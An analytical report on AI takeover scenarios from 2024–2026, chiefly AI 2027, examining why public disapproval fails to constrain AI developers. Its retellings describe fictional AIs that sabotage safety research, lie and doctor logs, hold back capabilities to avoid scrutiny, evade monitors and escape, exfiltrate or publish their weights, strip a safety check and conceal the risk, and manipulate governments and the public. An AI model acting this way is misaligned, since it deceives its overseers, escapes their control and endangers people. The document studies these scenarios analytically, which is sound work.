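# Public Disapproval That Fails to Constrain AI Developers in Takeover Scenarios, 2024–2026

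## The scenarios and the steps from disapproval to constraint

A takeover scenario is a dated, concrete story in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems end up with control that humans cannot take back. Forecasters, safety researchers and bloggers wrote several such stories between 2024 and 2026. The stories differ on how the AI systems win, but in a number of them people dislike and distrust the leading AI companies, tell pollsters so and sometimes march, yet hardly change what the companies do. These stories raise the question of how public disapproval of an industry leads to limits on it, and where that process can fail.

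The best-known of these stories, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), was published on April 3, 2025. It follows a fictional American company from the clumsy AI assistants of mid-2025 to systems that outthink every human by the end of 2027, and it has two endings. In one, AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, a small group of executives and officials keeps control of the AI.

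### Why people write the future as a story

The heads of several AI companies have forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at most mental work, within about five years. These forecasts leave out details that citizens and officials would want to know, such as who has the system, who else knows about it, and who could switch it off. The introduction to the web edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* gives two main reasons for filling those gaps with guesses. Writing out the whole sequence makes the writers notice questions they had skipped and sometimes changes how likely an event seems to them, and dated claims let other people check years later who was right. The introduction compares this work to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan. The European think tank CFG built its own AI scenarios in a similar way. It started from a systematic procedure,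 revised the drafts with outside experts, and asked the makers of existing scenarios, including *AI 2027*, for informal feedback.

The more details a forecast includes, the less likely it is that all of them will come true. If a story has ten independent details, each 80 percent likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11 percent, so even a very good forecaster who writes a long story will probably get some of it wrong. The AI Futures Project warned before publication that any forecast so specific would "inevitably be inaccurate".

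Eli Lifland, one of the authors, was more exact about this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said the team tried to write down what it thought most likely on the high-level points, including the AI systems' goals going wrong and the government's involvement. It also chose many smaller details that it knew were unlikely, because it had to choose something. The fictional company's exact approval rating is plainly one of these details. A government that races on despite voters' anger is much closer to the main forecast, so it deserves a harder test.

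### How the authors made *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project is a US nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. Its director and the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, did governance research at OpenAI, and in 2021 he published a forecast through 2026 that anticipated $100 million training runs and sweeping export controls on AI chips. Lifland is a competitive forecaster who at the time ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard, specialised in AI chips. These four wrote the content, and Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, then rewrote it in livelier prose, according to the project's *About Us* page.

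The AI 2027 team started from the present, wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote that, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again, several times. They wrote the catastrophic ending first, then a more hopeful branch from the same starting point. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland report that the hopeful branch was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a rather difficult situation. This order matters for interpreting the public's role, because the company kept going when the team followed their own expectations, and the public helps to slow it down in the branch they wrote with a better result in mind.

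The stated aim of *AI 2027* is predictive accuracy. Its writers deny mixing advice into the forecast in the hope of making it come true, and they say they hope none of it happens. They don't offer the hopeful branch as a plan either. They have given their advice separately, most recently in a proposal to delay superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) until 2040, reported in Axios' *First look* (2026). The weak public in *AI 2027* is therefore a prediction that polls and events can support or contradict.

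The story drew on feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI governance or AI engineering, and on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games about a crisis. The project's counts range from "more than a dozen" exercises behind the scenario to over 30 runs of the game, perhaps because they cover different dates. The game takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen a copy. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Most runs end with superintelligence, and in some the governments are inattentive and the leading company takes over the decisions.

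The exercises are weak evidence about the public. A dozen people with jobs in or near the industry can show how executives and officials might react to each other under time pressure, but they are much less informative about how a few hundred million other people would react. The game also assumes that no major government has stepped in before it opens in April 2027, which matters a great deal here. The stated reason is that serious intervention seems unlikely before some company has an automated research engineer, but running the game can't confirm this because it is a premise. AI 2027 calls its forecast through 2026 substantially more grounded than the rest, because up to then it could mostly extend existing trends, but nearly all the scenes in which Americans turn on the company fall in 2027.

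### The cast and the plot

The leading American company is OpenBrain, a name invented to avoid singling out a real firm. Its successive models are Agent-1 to Agent-5. Its American rivals are three to nine months behind, but in a follow-up, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two rivals trail by only one month. China's ruling party backs DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. In Washington the main figure is the President, whose advisers include leaders of the tech industry. The Oversight Committee, a joint body of company and government members, appears late in the story and decides whether OpenBrain slows down.

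In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is building the world's largest datacenters in late 2025 and focusing on models that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, Agent-1 helps the company improve its algorithms 50 percent faster. China's leader pools the country's researchers and much of its computing power around DeepCent, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal the unreleased Agent-2 from OpenBrain. A month later, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which codes better than any human. In July it releases a cheaper version, which sells very well but does not improve public opinion of the company. By September, Agent-4 is helping OpenBrain make a year of algorithmic progress every week, but it is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. Safety researchers find circumstantial evidence that it is sabotaging their work. In October a whistleblower leaks their memo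 to the *New York Times*, the public and Congress react with outrage, and the White House sets up the Oversight Committee. With DeepCent two months behind, the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The scenario then splits into a race ending, in which the work continues, and a slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain pauses to reassess.

### The year in the title

Many readers thought the authors expected all this by 2027. On November 22, 2025, the authors added a note to the site saying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 5 percent to the years before 2027, 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028 and 12 percent to 2029, and spreads the remaining 48 percent thinly over the decades after that. Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2029, the year by which the total passes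 one half.

The note was consistent with what the team had said at publication. A footnote in the scenario described it as something like the team's mode. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the project and that they kept the earlier year partly because changing it would be annoying. Still, the team admitted in a later post, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

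Since then the estimates have moved in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75. At the slower rate, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved back toward earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecasting that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. That assumption matters for the public's influence, because every extra year is another in which voters, legislators and courts might bring about such a slowdown.

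### Five steps

For public disapproval to stop a developer, five things have to happen:

1. People must know what the developer is building.
2. They must care enough to act.
3. Their demands must reach someone able to stop the developer.
4. That person must choose to stop it, in time.
5. The public's opinion must remain its own.

This report divides the story into ordered steps to locate each failure of the public and compare it with real polls and politics. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not divide it this way.

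The public may not know what a developer's newest models can do because of internal deployment, in which a company uses a model for its own work before, or without, releasing it. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain is using Agent-2 to speed up its research in January 2027, while ordinary customers cannot use the model. Such a company can be truthful about every product it sells and still leave the public months behind on what its AI can do.

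Pollsters measure approval separately from how much people care about an issue. Net approval is the share of people who approve minus the share who disapprove, in percentage points. OpenBrain's is −35 in July 2027, with 25 percent approving and 60 percent disapproving. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, and pollsters often measure it by asking people to name the country's most important problem. After the leak in October, 20 percent of Americans name AI. That would be remarkably high for a new issue, but the other 80 percent name something else or nothing, and many of them presumably dislike OpenBrain too. People can disapprove of an AI company for years without ever voting, protesting or canceling a subscription over it.

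Democratic leverage is the power of citizens to change what a developer does, through elections, legislatures, courts, protest or the market. In *AI 2027*, Congress tries to use it by subpoenaing OpenBrain's executives after the leak. But leverage achieves little when it acts on a body that can't stop the developer. *AI 2027* treats the executive branch as basically the only actor that can stop OpenBrain by February 2027. A footnote dismisses Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too far out of the loop. If that is wrong, public pressure through them might still constrain OpenBrain.

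If the demand does reach the President or the committee, it will meet the race argument, which holds that slowing down would give a rival company or country the lead, and with it decisive power. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders worry in September 2027 that pausing alone could give China the AI lead. The argument only has to delay the decision, because AI 2027 puts the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control at December 2027, two months after the leak and eleven months before the next national elections.

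The requirement that opinion remain the public's own applies at every step, because whoever can shape what people believe can also shape what they know, how much they mind and what they ask for. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI systems themselves acquire this power. Manipulation can also work against the developer, as it does earlier in the scenario, where Chinese and Russian propaganda bots have spent years turning Americans against AI before the leak.

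Like a detailed story, this path becomes less probable with each added requirement. If each of the five requirements had an 80 percent chance of being met, independently of the others, all five would be met only about a third of the time. But the requirements may not be independent, since a single leak can inform people, alarm them and frighten a President in the same week. Politicians also act on anger they merely expect, which can bring a rule into force before most voters have heard of the problem. And officials can stop a developer for their own reasons. The White House of October 2027 worries about a private company growing too powerful as well as about public opinion, so if it did call a halt, it would be hard to say how much public disapproval had contributed.

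## What the public does in AI 2027

Before the vote on Agent-4, *AI 2027* usually mentions the American public for only a sentence or two, in chapters about something else. The story follows executives, officials and AI systems, and the public appears as a crowd, a poll result or a worry in the White House. Most of these appearances draw some response, though rarely the one the public wanted.

| Date | Event | Who responds | What changes |
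|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Nobody | Nothing |
| July 2027 | 25% approve of OpenBrain, 60% disapprove, 15% are unsure | Nobody at first | Nothing; its new model sells very well |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain's net approval falls towards −40 | White House | Job training and unemployment insurance |
| October 2027 | Memo leaks; 20% name AI the most important problem | Congress | Subpoenas |
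| October 2027 | Allies learn that they saw only obsolete models | European leaders, then India, Israel, Russia and China | Summits demand a pause; none follows |
| October 2027 | Backlash adds to officials' own fears | White House | Oversight Committee |
| October 2027 | OpenBrain's employees protest | White House | The chief executive stays |

### From the first protest to the leak

The Washington protest comes at the end of a year in which the stock market has risen 30 percent. OpenBrain has just released Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1. AI has taken some jobs and created others. Junior programmers are struggling because the AIs can do everything that a computer science degree teaches. Many people fear that the next models will take their jobs too, and 10,000 people, about one American in 34,000, join the protest. No politician responds, and the scenario does not mention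 the protest again.

Right after the protest, the Department of Defense begins buying much more from OpenBrain, including cyber work and data analysis. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a footnote that the contract is public but that OpenBrain doesn't draw attention to it. Most voters probably never notice the contract, but it matters more than the protest because officials amend it in October 2027 to create the Oversight Committee, which gives the government influence over OpenBrain.

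The public almost disappears from the story in the first half of 2027. AI climbs from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities in February because officials have just learned that Agent-2 is nearly as good at hacking as the best humans, not because of pressure from voters.

In July, OpenBrain's American rivals push for rules to slow it down because they are losing. They are too late, since OpenBrain already has the President's support. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini. AI 2027 gives its first approval figures at this point, a net −35, and attributes them to the public still seeing AI as a Big Tech plot to steal its jobs.

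Many of the people who disapprove presumably also use Agent-3-mini, which is very useful for office work and games. New apps flood the market, and 10 percent of Americans, mostly young, consider an AI a close friend. Nobody in the story organizes a boycott, and one probably wouldn't have slowed the research, which runs on a stronger model that customers can't use. The people who disapprove also don't seem to agree on what they want. Enthusiasts celebrate, skeptics point out what Agent-3-mini can't do, and there is no shared view of what is going on. A politician who reads that 60 percent disapprove still doesn't know whether those people want a ban, a tax or their old jobs back.

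By August the White House understands that AI is deeply unpopular. It responds to people's fear of losing their jobs by offering job training and unemployment insurance. It also reminds them that the stock market is booming, then concentrates on staying ahead of China. The job assistance doesn't affect how fast OpenBrain builds new models, and at this point the public doesn't know enough about those models to ask for a slower pace.

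### The leak and the committee

In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. Besides the signs of misalignment, the article reports tests showing that the model has extreme capabilities in biological weapons and persuasion and could automate most white-collar jobs, so it alarms readers with quite different fears. AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but according to Kokotajlo and Lifland unemployment has risen only 1 percent in a year and is still well within its historic range. *AI 2027* evidently assumes that a large backlash doesn't need mass unemployment first.

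The tech industry and the intelligence agencies reply that there is an arms race and America has to win it. Congress isn't convinced. It subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team, and many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority. Some worry about lost jobs, others about misalignment or misuse of the model. But the story has no hearing or bill before the vote, which takes place in the same month as the leak and so leaves Congress little time to act.

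Foreign governments also have a grievance, because the US has kept them content with glimpses of old models. European leaders accuse the US of creating a rogue AI and hold summits to demand a pause. China joins in, which makes sense because DeepCent is two months behind and would gain from an American pause. AI 2027 does not mention the summits having any effect on the vote.

The White House sets up the Oversight Committee and tells the public that OpenBrain was out of control but that the government has now established the oversight it needed.

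The public backlash probably explains at least the timing of the government's decision to take a share in running OpenBrain. Officials had talked about nationalizing the company in February and had drawn up plans to seize its rivals' datacenters in August, but they took a share in running it only after the backlash, and within weeks. It is less clear how much the backlash contributed to the decision itself. Officials were already nervous before the memo appeared, because the speed of AI progress had kept surprising them for a year, and the leak may have alarmed some of them directly. The AI Futures Project lists misalignment, the concentration of power in a private company, and ordinary concerns such as job loss as the worries behind the decision. Of these, only job loss is plainly something voters had been complaining about.

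The committee gives government members a say over Agent-4. In September, the safety team asks OpenBrain's leaders to stop using the model until it has been tested further. The leaders are interested but keep using it. In October, the concerned researchers make their case again, this time to the committee. Without the backlash, there might have been no vote.

The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but drops the idea after intense protests by the company's employees. AI 2027 includes no figure for these protests, but OpenBrain had roughly 3,000 people in early 2026, so the protesters are probably fewer than the crowd in Washington a year earlier. The employees may succeed partly because OpenBrain still needs them. Removing the human researchers in June would have slowed research by half, and the Washington protesters had nothing comparable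 to withhold.

The employees' success doesn't obviously help anyone worried about Agent-4. The chief executive they protect later feigns neutrality before the committee and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed. The chief executive probably has a vote on the committee, so the employees may also have preserved a vote for continuing.

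### Two members out of ten

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4 inside OpenBrain. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Since there are ten votes, two members changing sides are enough to turn one result into the other. If only one of them changed sides the vote would be 5–5, and Agent-4 would probably stay in use, because a tied committee normally leaves things as they are. (The story has no rule for ties.)

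AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment, but it gives no such explanation for the vote to continue. The two endings share everything up to the vote, including the leak, the subpoenas and the 20 percent of Americans who name AI as the country's most important problem. The committee faces the same public pressure in both, so that pressure can't by itself explain the different results. Two members must also have been more frightened in one ending than in the other, more afraid of taking the blame, or perhaps just persuaded differently on the day.

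Suppose, using invented probabilities, that each of the body's ten members independently has a 40 percent chance of voting to slow down. At least six would then do so about 17 percent of the time. If public anger raised each member's chance to 60 percent, at least six would do so about 63 percent of the time. So pressure that moderately affects each member can have a large effect on the outcome if the group is small and closely divided.

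Real members would not decide independently, because they have heard the same briefings and watch each other. Public anger would also affect them differently. An official can lose office at the next election, while an executive whose company already has 60 percent of the country against it may feel there is little left to lose. Congress has subpoenaed administration officials and OpenBrain executives, and the committee is drawn from government and OpenBrain's leadership, so some of the ten may well have imagined testifying under oath. This isn't in the story, but it is one of the few ways Congress could have affected the vote in time.

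Public pressure matters in *AI 2027*, although neither the public nor Congress can stop OpenBrain directly. The public can make the committee's ten members uncomfortable, and in one of the two endings that is enough to make them slow down. *AI 2027* presents the other ending, the race, as more plausible. It endorses the committee's decision to slow down but does not endorse many of the other choices in both endings.

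### The last public demand in the race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain tells the public that it is adding safety measures, but these are quick fixes that make the warning signs go away.

The public makes one more demand in November 2027, when DeepCent is three months behind OpenBrain. China's leader, afraid of both American superiority and misaligned AI, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, and most Americans support negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning. He nods, and the race continues.

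This scene shows weaker public influence than the October vote does. In October people were angry about many things at once, but by November a majority supports one specific step, the other side has offered to take it, and an elected President can agree to it. He still sides with the company. The Oversight Committee doesn't vote on the offer, so there aren't even two wavering members to win over.

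From then on Agent-5 increasingly manages what officials and voters believe, and by mid-2028 people who lose their jobs to AI are happy about it. The race ending never mentions the 2028 election.

### The public after the vote to slow down

In the slowdown ending, the President and OpenBrain's chief executive announce that they are taking safety very seriously, but this doesn't placate the public. Some people want AI shut down completely, while others want to race faster. Some want the government to save them, and others blame it for the problem. Activists talk about a universal basic income and open-source AI. The public mood turns increasingly against AI, but people don't agree on a complaint, and Congress passes only a few payments to displaced workers, similar to those it made during the COVID pandemic. Like the job training in August, the payments help people who have lost their jobs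 and don't affect what OpenBrain builds.

According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, AI now tops Gallup's poll on the country's biggest problem for the first time, at 20 percent. The figure is the same as before the vote, so either this is the same poll or concern has stopped growing.

After the committee's vote, OpenBrain at first keeps Agent-4 running and only locks the memory its copies share, so they have to message each other in English, which humans and weaker AIs can check. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier research and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain's leadership switches Agent-4 off only after this. A footnote by Kokotajlo and Lifland adds that this evidence would have been far more than enough for most people, so a typical member of the public would have shut Agent-4 down sooner and on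 weaker evidence than the leadership did.

The slowdown is short. Agent-4 made AI research 70 times faster, and Safer-1, the more transparent model that replaces it, makes it only 20 times faster. But by January 2028 a successor, Safer-2, roughly matches Agent-4 as it was in October, and in February Safer-3 makes research 200 times faster. Measured this way, the vote delays OpenBrain by about three months. It also gives OpenBrain a model whose reasoning humans can read, which probably matters more than the delay, because researchers work out how to align Safer-2 by reading that reasoning.

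OpenBrain also grows despite Americans' dislike of it. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to close down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. The plan works because the heads of the other companies cooperate in exchange for a place in the project, and nobody asks the public. The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten tech executives and five to ten government officials, including the President, but Congress has no seat of its own.

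By February 2028 job losses are accelerating, and populists on the left and right demand stricter controls on AI. After consulting his advisers and the committee, the President chooses to race China for a decisive advantage, and the slowdown that public pressure helped bring about ends.

### The 2028 election

When the Vice President competes in the Super Tuesday primaries in March 2028, AI is voters' top concern, and they mostly want it to stop. The AI Futures Project puts OpenBrain's net approval at around −20. That is 15 points higher than in July 2027, although the public in the scenario has become more anti-AI since then. The slowdown may have earned the company some credit, or the two figures may be inconsistent.

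Voters who want AI development to stop have no candidate to vote for. Every candidate supports a safety net for people who lose their jobs, some "AI for good" schemes and toughness towards OpenBrain's leadership, and promises some combination of winning the race with China and staying safe. Voters can still punish the administration, and in March they seem ready to, since the Vice President is trailing badly.

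The Vice President campaigns on the administration's record of preventing dangerous superintelligence. In April OpenBrain builds Safer-4, a superintelligence. Some people beg for more time to check whether it is safe, but DeepCent is close behind and OpenBrain goes on. In May the President announces the achievement, and the Vice President gives a stirring speech about it when he accepts his party's nomination. AI 2027 describes no angry reaction.

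The public has more influence over how the committee treats the election. Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the committee members don't all support the same candidate. They can't get its help in secret, because they can all see the records of each other's conversations with it. They give both major parties equal access. Some members do this out of idealism, but there is also an implicit threat that someone would blow the whistle. The committee expects that Congress, the courts and the public would react badly if it decided who won, so the public influences its decision without having to protest.

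Over the summer, the Vice President's standing recovers. The administration releases more information, the arms buildup with China slows, and in July the two countries agree on a treaty under which both will replace their AI chips with ones that can only run AIs bound by its terms. The governments sign partly because of public support for a deal. Americans are overjoyed by the treaty and feel optimistic about AI for the first time in years.

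But the public doesn't know what is in the treaty, because the text they see is a decoy. The American and Chinese AIs have negotiated a separate deal, which Safer-4 reports accurately to the White House and the Chinese AI hides from its own government. Since May, Americans have also been using a smaller version of Safer-4 that is secretly instructed to improve public sentiment around AI. The treaty would probably have been popular without this influence, but nobody in the story could say how much of the new optimism people arrived at on their own.

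In *AI 2027*, people at town halls in September ask the Vice President who controls the AIs. He refers vaguely to a group of national security experts and technocrats. When his opponent says Congress should be in charge, he replies that Congress would be too slow. This mostly satisfies the public. He has a five-point lead by then, and he wins easily in November.

### Who ends up in control

The slowdown ending has one more protest scene, in China. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread there, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup and democratic elections follow. American and Chinese AIs had been planning this for years. Much the same happens in other countries. Unlike the crowd in Washington, the Chinese protesters see their government fall, though it's hard to say how much they contributed.

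Americans still have an elected government, but the Oversight Committee controls the AIs. In an appendix, the AI Futures Project argues that people would eventually notice how much power the committee had and demand that it return that power to democratic institutions. The committee would then have to give way or use the AIs to end democracy, and the project considers both outcomes plausible. In the better one, a member who objects to a power grab might alert the press or Congress. Congress could do little against a united committee that had AIs throughout the government, industry and the military, but it could have real influence if the members were divided.

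Kokotajlo and Lifland expect people to find out who runs the country because intelligence has become so cheap that anyone could use an AI to investigate. The committee could prevent this by allowing only AIs that hide the truth, which Kokotajlo and Lifland would count as subverting democracy. If power did pass to Congress and some members tried to keep it, others might be able to hold them off until the public could vote in the next election. But Kokotajlo and Lifland think the main struggle most likely took place among the committee members in 2028, when the Vice President's answer at the town halls was enough for most people.

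## How other scenarios of 2024–2026 portray the public

In *AI 2027*, Americans find out what OpenBrain is doing, object, and mostly fail to constrain it. Other scenarios portray the public differently. In two takeover stories, people seem never to learn what the AI is up to before it starts killing them. In another, four deaths and a wave of protests lead Congress to pass a law, and a few months later the President shuts down the most dangerous model. One writer imagines people who come to trust AI more than almost anything else they read.

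*AI 2027* portrays the public as angry but mostly ineffective. Independent agreement among many forecasters would be a modest reason to believe this, but most have not reached the same view separately, and the story with the most successful protesters comes from the same nonprofit as *AI 2027*.

### The race narrative of 2024

Many people in AI read *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He expected AGI around 2027 and superintelligence soon after. He argued that the US must stay ahead of China and that its government would end up running the project. He treats loss of control as a danger to manage but doesn't narrate one, so the series is a race narrative, not a takeover scenario. Ordinary citizens barely matter in it. Officials step in without public protest because they come to see AI as a question of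 national security. Several detailed takeover stories followed in 2025 and 2026.

### Sable and U3

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the world to stop building superintelligence. The middle part of the book is a story about Sable, a model newly trained by a fictional company called Galvanic. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 chips to test it on hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. During the night, Sable's thinking changes so much that the company's alarms no longer detect dangerous thoughts, and Sable concludes that it could do more if it escaped.

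Sable could prove the Riemann Hypothesis that night, but it holds back. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the makers of a 40-minute video version, quotes the reason, which is that a proof would attract unwanted attention. A machine's proof would presumably have been front-page news, and many people would have asked what else the machine could do. Instead, Galvanic's engineers find a few modest theorems the next morning and are pleased.

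From then on, people know Sable only as a product. Galvanic sells it to companies, Sable steals a copy of itself, and then it secretly replaces the consumer version, Sable-mini, with one of its own design. Copies of Sable-mini befriend lonely people, do remote jobs behind AI-generated faces, and earn money. Sable also influences lobbyists and holds back rival developers, partly by creating scandals about them. This is odd in a story without a public backlash, because it implies that scandal can hurt an AI company, though here an AI chooses which companies are hurt.

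Then a virus that Sable designed escapes from an institute in San Francisco. The authorities arrest a researcher, who claims that an AI suggested his project. His logs show that his model repeatedly warned him against it, so the suspect is a human and the AI seems to have behaved well. The virus gives people up to twelve kinds of cancer. Every suitable chip on Earth runs Sable-mini, which can propose a cure for one patient in about an hour. After six months, a tenth of humanity is dead. The scenario mentions resistance to automation only when that resistance ends, because so many workers have died that nobody objects to machines doing their jobs. About three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable becomes superintelligent, and what it builds wipes out humanity.

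The Sable story, as SuperSummary recounts it, leaves the public out rather than showing people learn what Sable is and fail to stop it. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they made the company cautious so that readers wouldn't attribute Sable's success to the writers' cynicism about AI companies. Under *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* they add that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of events, since Sable could plausibly have become superintelligent almost at once. They could also have given Sable a vigilant public to outwit, but SuperSummary's account has no journalist who gets hold of the story and no senator who asks about it.

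Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider the public helpless. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander reports MIRI's view that people might be ready to rise up against AI if someone put the case to them clearly. Yudkowsky and Soares also present only the story's ending as a real prediction, and only if companies keep developing AI in an arms race. Because the story assumes that nobody stops the companies, it is not evidence that the public couldn't stop them. Under *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* they argue that extra time matters only if humanity uses it to change course.

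*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) tells a faster story about an AI called U3, summarized here from an AI-generated abstract. U3 automates its developer's research. Some people worry about its alignment and its indecipherable thoughts, but competition between companies and between countries leads the developer to largely ignore these concerns. U3 becomes superintelligent, takes control of the company's infrastructure and spreads to rival nations. It uses fabricated intelligence to start a war between major powers, then releases engineered pathogens. Some humans collaborate with U3, which confines the few survivors to managed environments.

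In the one-paragraph abstract of Clymer's story, nobody outside the company and the governments has an opinion about U3 before the war. The deception is aimed at governments and would work whatever voters believed. An abstract that short could easily leave out a protest or a poll, so grouping the story with Sable's is tentative.

### Four deaths and a new law

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* has the most effective public of any of these takeover stories. Its author wrote it during MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were heavily involved in choosing what happens. OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it. Some executives at the companies want to save computing power for research, but they lose to those who want to sell their best agents before a competitor does. In May and June 2027,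 the companies start selling agents that can do much of the work of software engineers and other remote workers, unemployment spikes, and public opinion of AI plummets.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a hospital network then asks NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update the software that dispenses its drugs. To make the program faster, Neuro-2 removes a rarely triggered safety check, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find in the model's logs that it knew an overdose was possible and didn't tell the engineers.

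People are already angry about job losses and suicides, and protests break out in several states. NeuroMorph withdraws Neuro-2 immediately. The White House places more federal staff in oversight positions at all the companies. Congress passes a long-debated bill that requires the companies to give the Department of Energy their leading models' weights (the numbers that make up a model) for national security tests. The bill also authorizes $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. By August, NeuroMorph has raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 4 to 9 percent. OpenBrain, which has the lead, stays at 3 percent and doesn't slow down.

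The whistleblower's leak comes in October, as in *AI 2027*. Under intense pressure, OpenBrain locks the memory that copies of Agent-4 share. The President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to examine each other for misalignment, with the Department of Energy in charge. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has already doctored its own logs and spends the week casting suspicion on Elara-3. The White House still decides that it can't keep running a model that is more likely than not misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders wait for stronger evidence, switching Agent-4 off only after they catch it lying.

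The protesters probably deserve only indirect credit for this. The President's advisers reason that if a misaligned AI wins the race, neither the US nor China does, and votes play no part in that reasoning. But Congress approved new powers and money after the hospital deaths, and these probably make it easier for the Department of Energy to run the tests. If so, public anger in June still affects events in October, in a way that opinion polls would not show.

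The shutdown stops one model, but the race continues. Chinese hackers already have a copy of Agent-4, because it deliberately let them steal one. In November the US falls behind China for the first time, and the President uses emergency powers to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, where more than 300,000 automated researchers work on improving Elara-3. Elaris spends 20 percent of its computing power on alignment and control, compared with OpenBrain's 3 percent. The tightest limit on developers comes in January 2028, when a treaty shuts down roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing power for months. The treaty comes from a settlement the AIs negotiated among themselves, not from American protests. People greet it with relief, but it conceals a deal that gives two misaligned AIs three quarters of outer space.

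The author attributes the difference from *AI 2027* largely to earlier deployment. People who have lost work to AI and read about the hospital are ready to take the leaked memo seriously. This is plausible, since a memo about a secret model is easier to dismiss if no model has hurt anyone yet. But the author also assumed a somewhat more competent US government and an easier alignment problem. A more competent government might have shut Agent-4 down because of the memo alone, so readers can't tell from the story how much the earlier deployment contributed.

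A commenter under the post objected that the author gives the population and the government too much credit, and that people won't care. The commenter cited a survey in which only 28 percent knew that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, while 45 percent thought it looks answers up in a database. The survey is weak evidence for the objection, because people don't need to know how language models work to be angry that a hospital's AI killed four people. The commenter's other claim, that AI comes last when pollsters ask which issues matter, is a stronger objection, because in the story Congress takes up a bill within weeks of one incident. Kokotajlo said the run of upheavals followed by a grand treaty feels a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar things happen quite often in his team's tabletop exercises.

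### Taking the AI's side

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 publishes its own weights online after its shutdown and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It claims that the US switched it off because it refused to serve American dominance. It concedes that the leaders have good reason not to trust it completely, but argues that they have even better reason not to trust the US. The US offers to share 15 percent of its AI computing power with countries that let American inspectors into their large datacenters. More than a dozen refuse, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, and begin using Agent-4 for low-stakes work.

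Citizens seem less sure of this choice than the leaders who make it. Even after the treaty, many people in the countries that host Agent-4 worry about relying on an AI they don't fully trust. More and more governments call on the US to halt its AI development. European leaders attempt similar international pressure in *AI 2027*, but here Agent-4 and its Chinese ally amplify the calls through tens of thousands of fake accounts.

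In this part of the plot, public distrust can help an AI rather than restrain it, because people who distrust the AI may distrust the government that wants to control it even more.

### Trust and contentment

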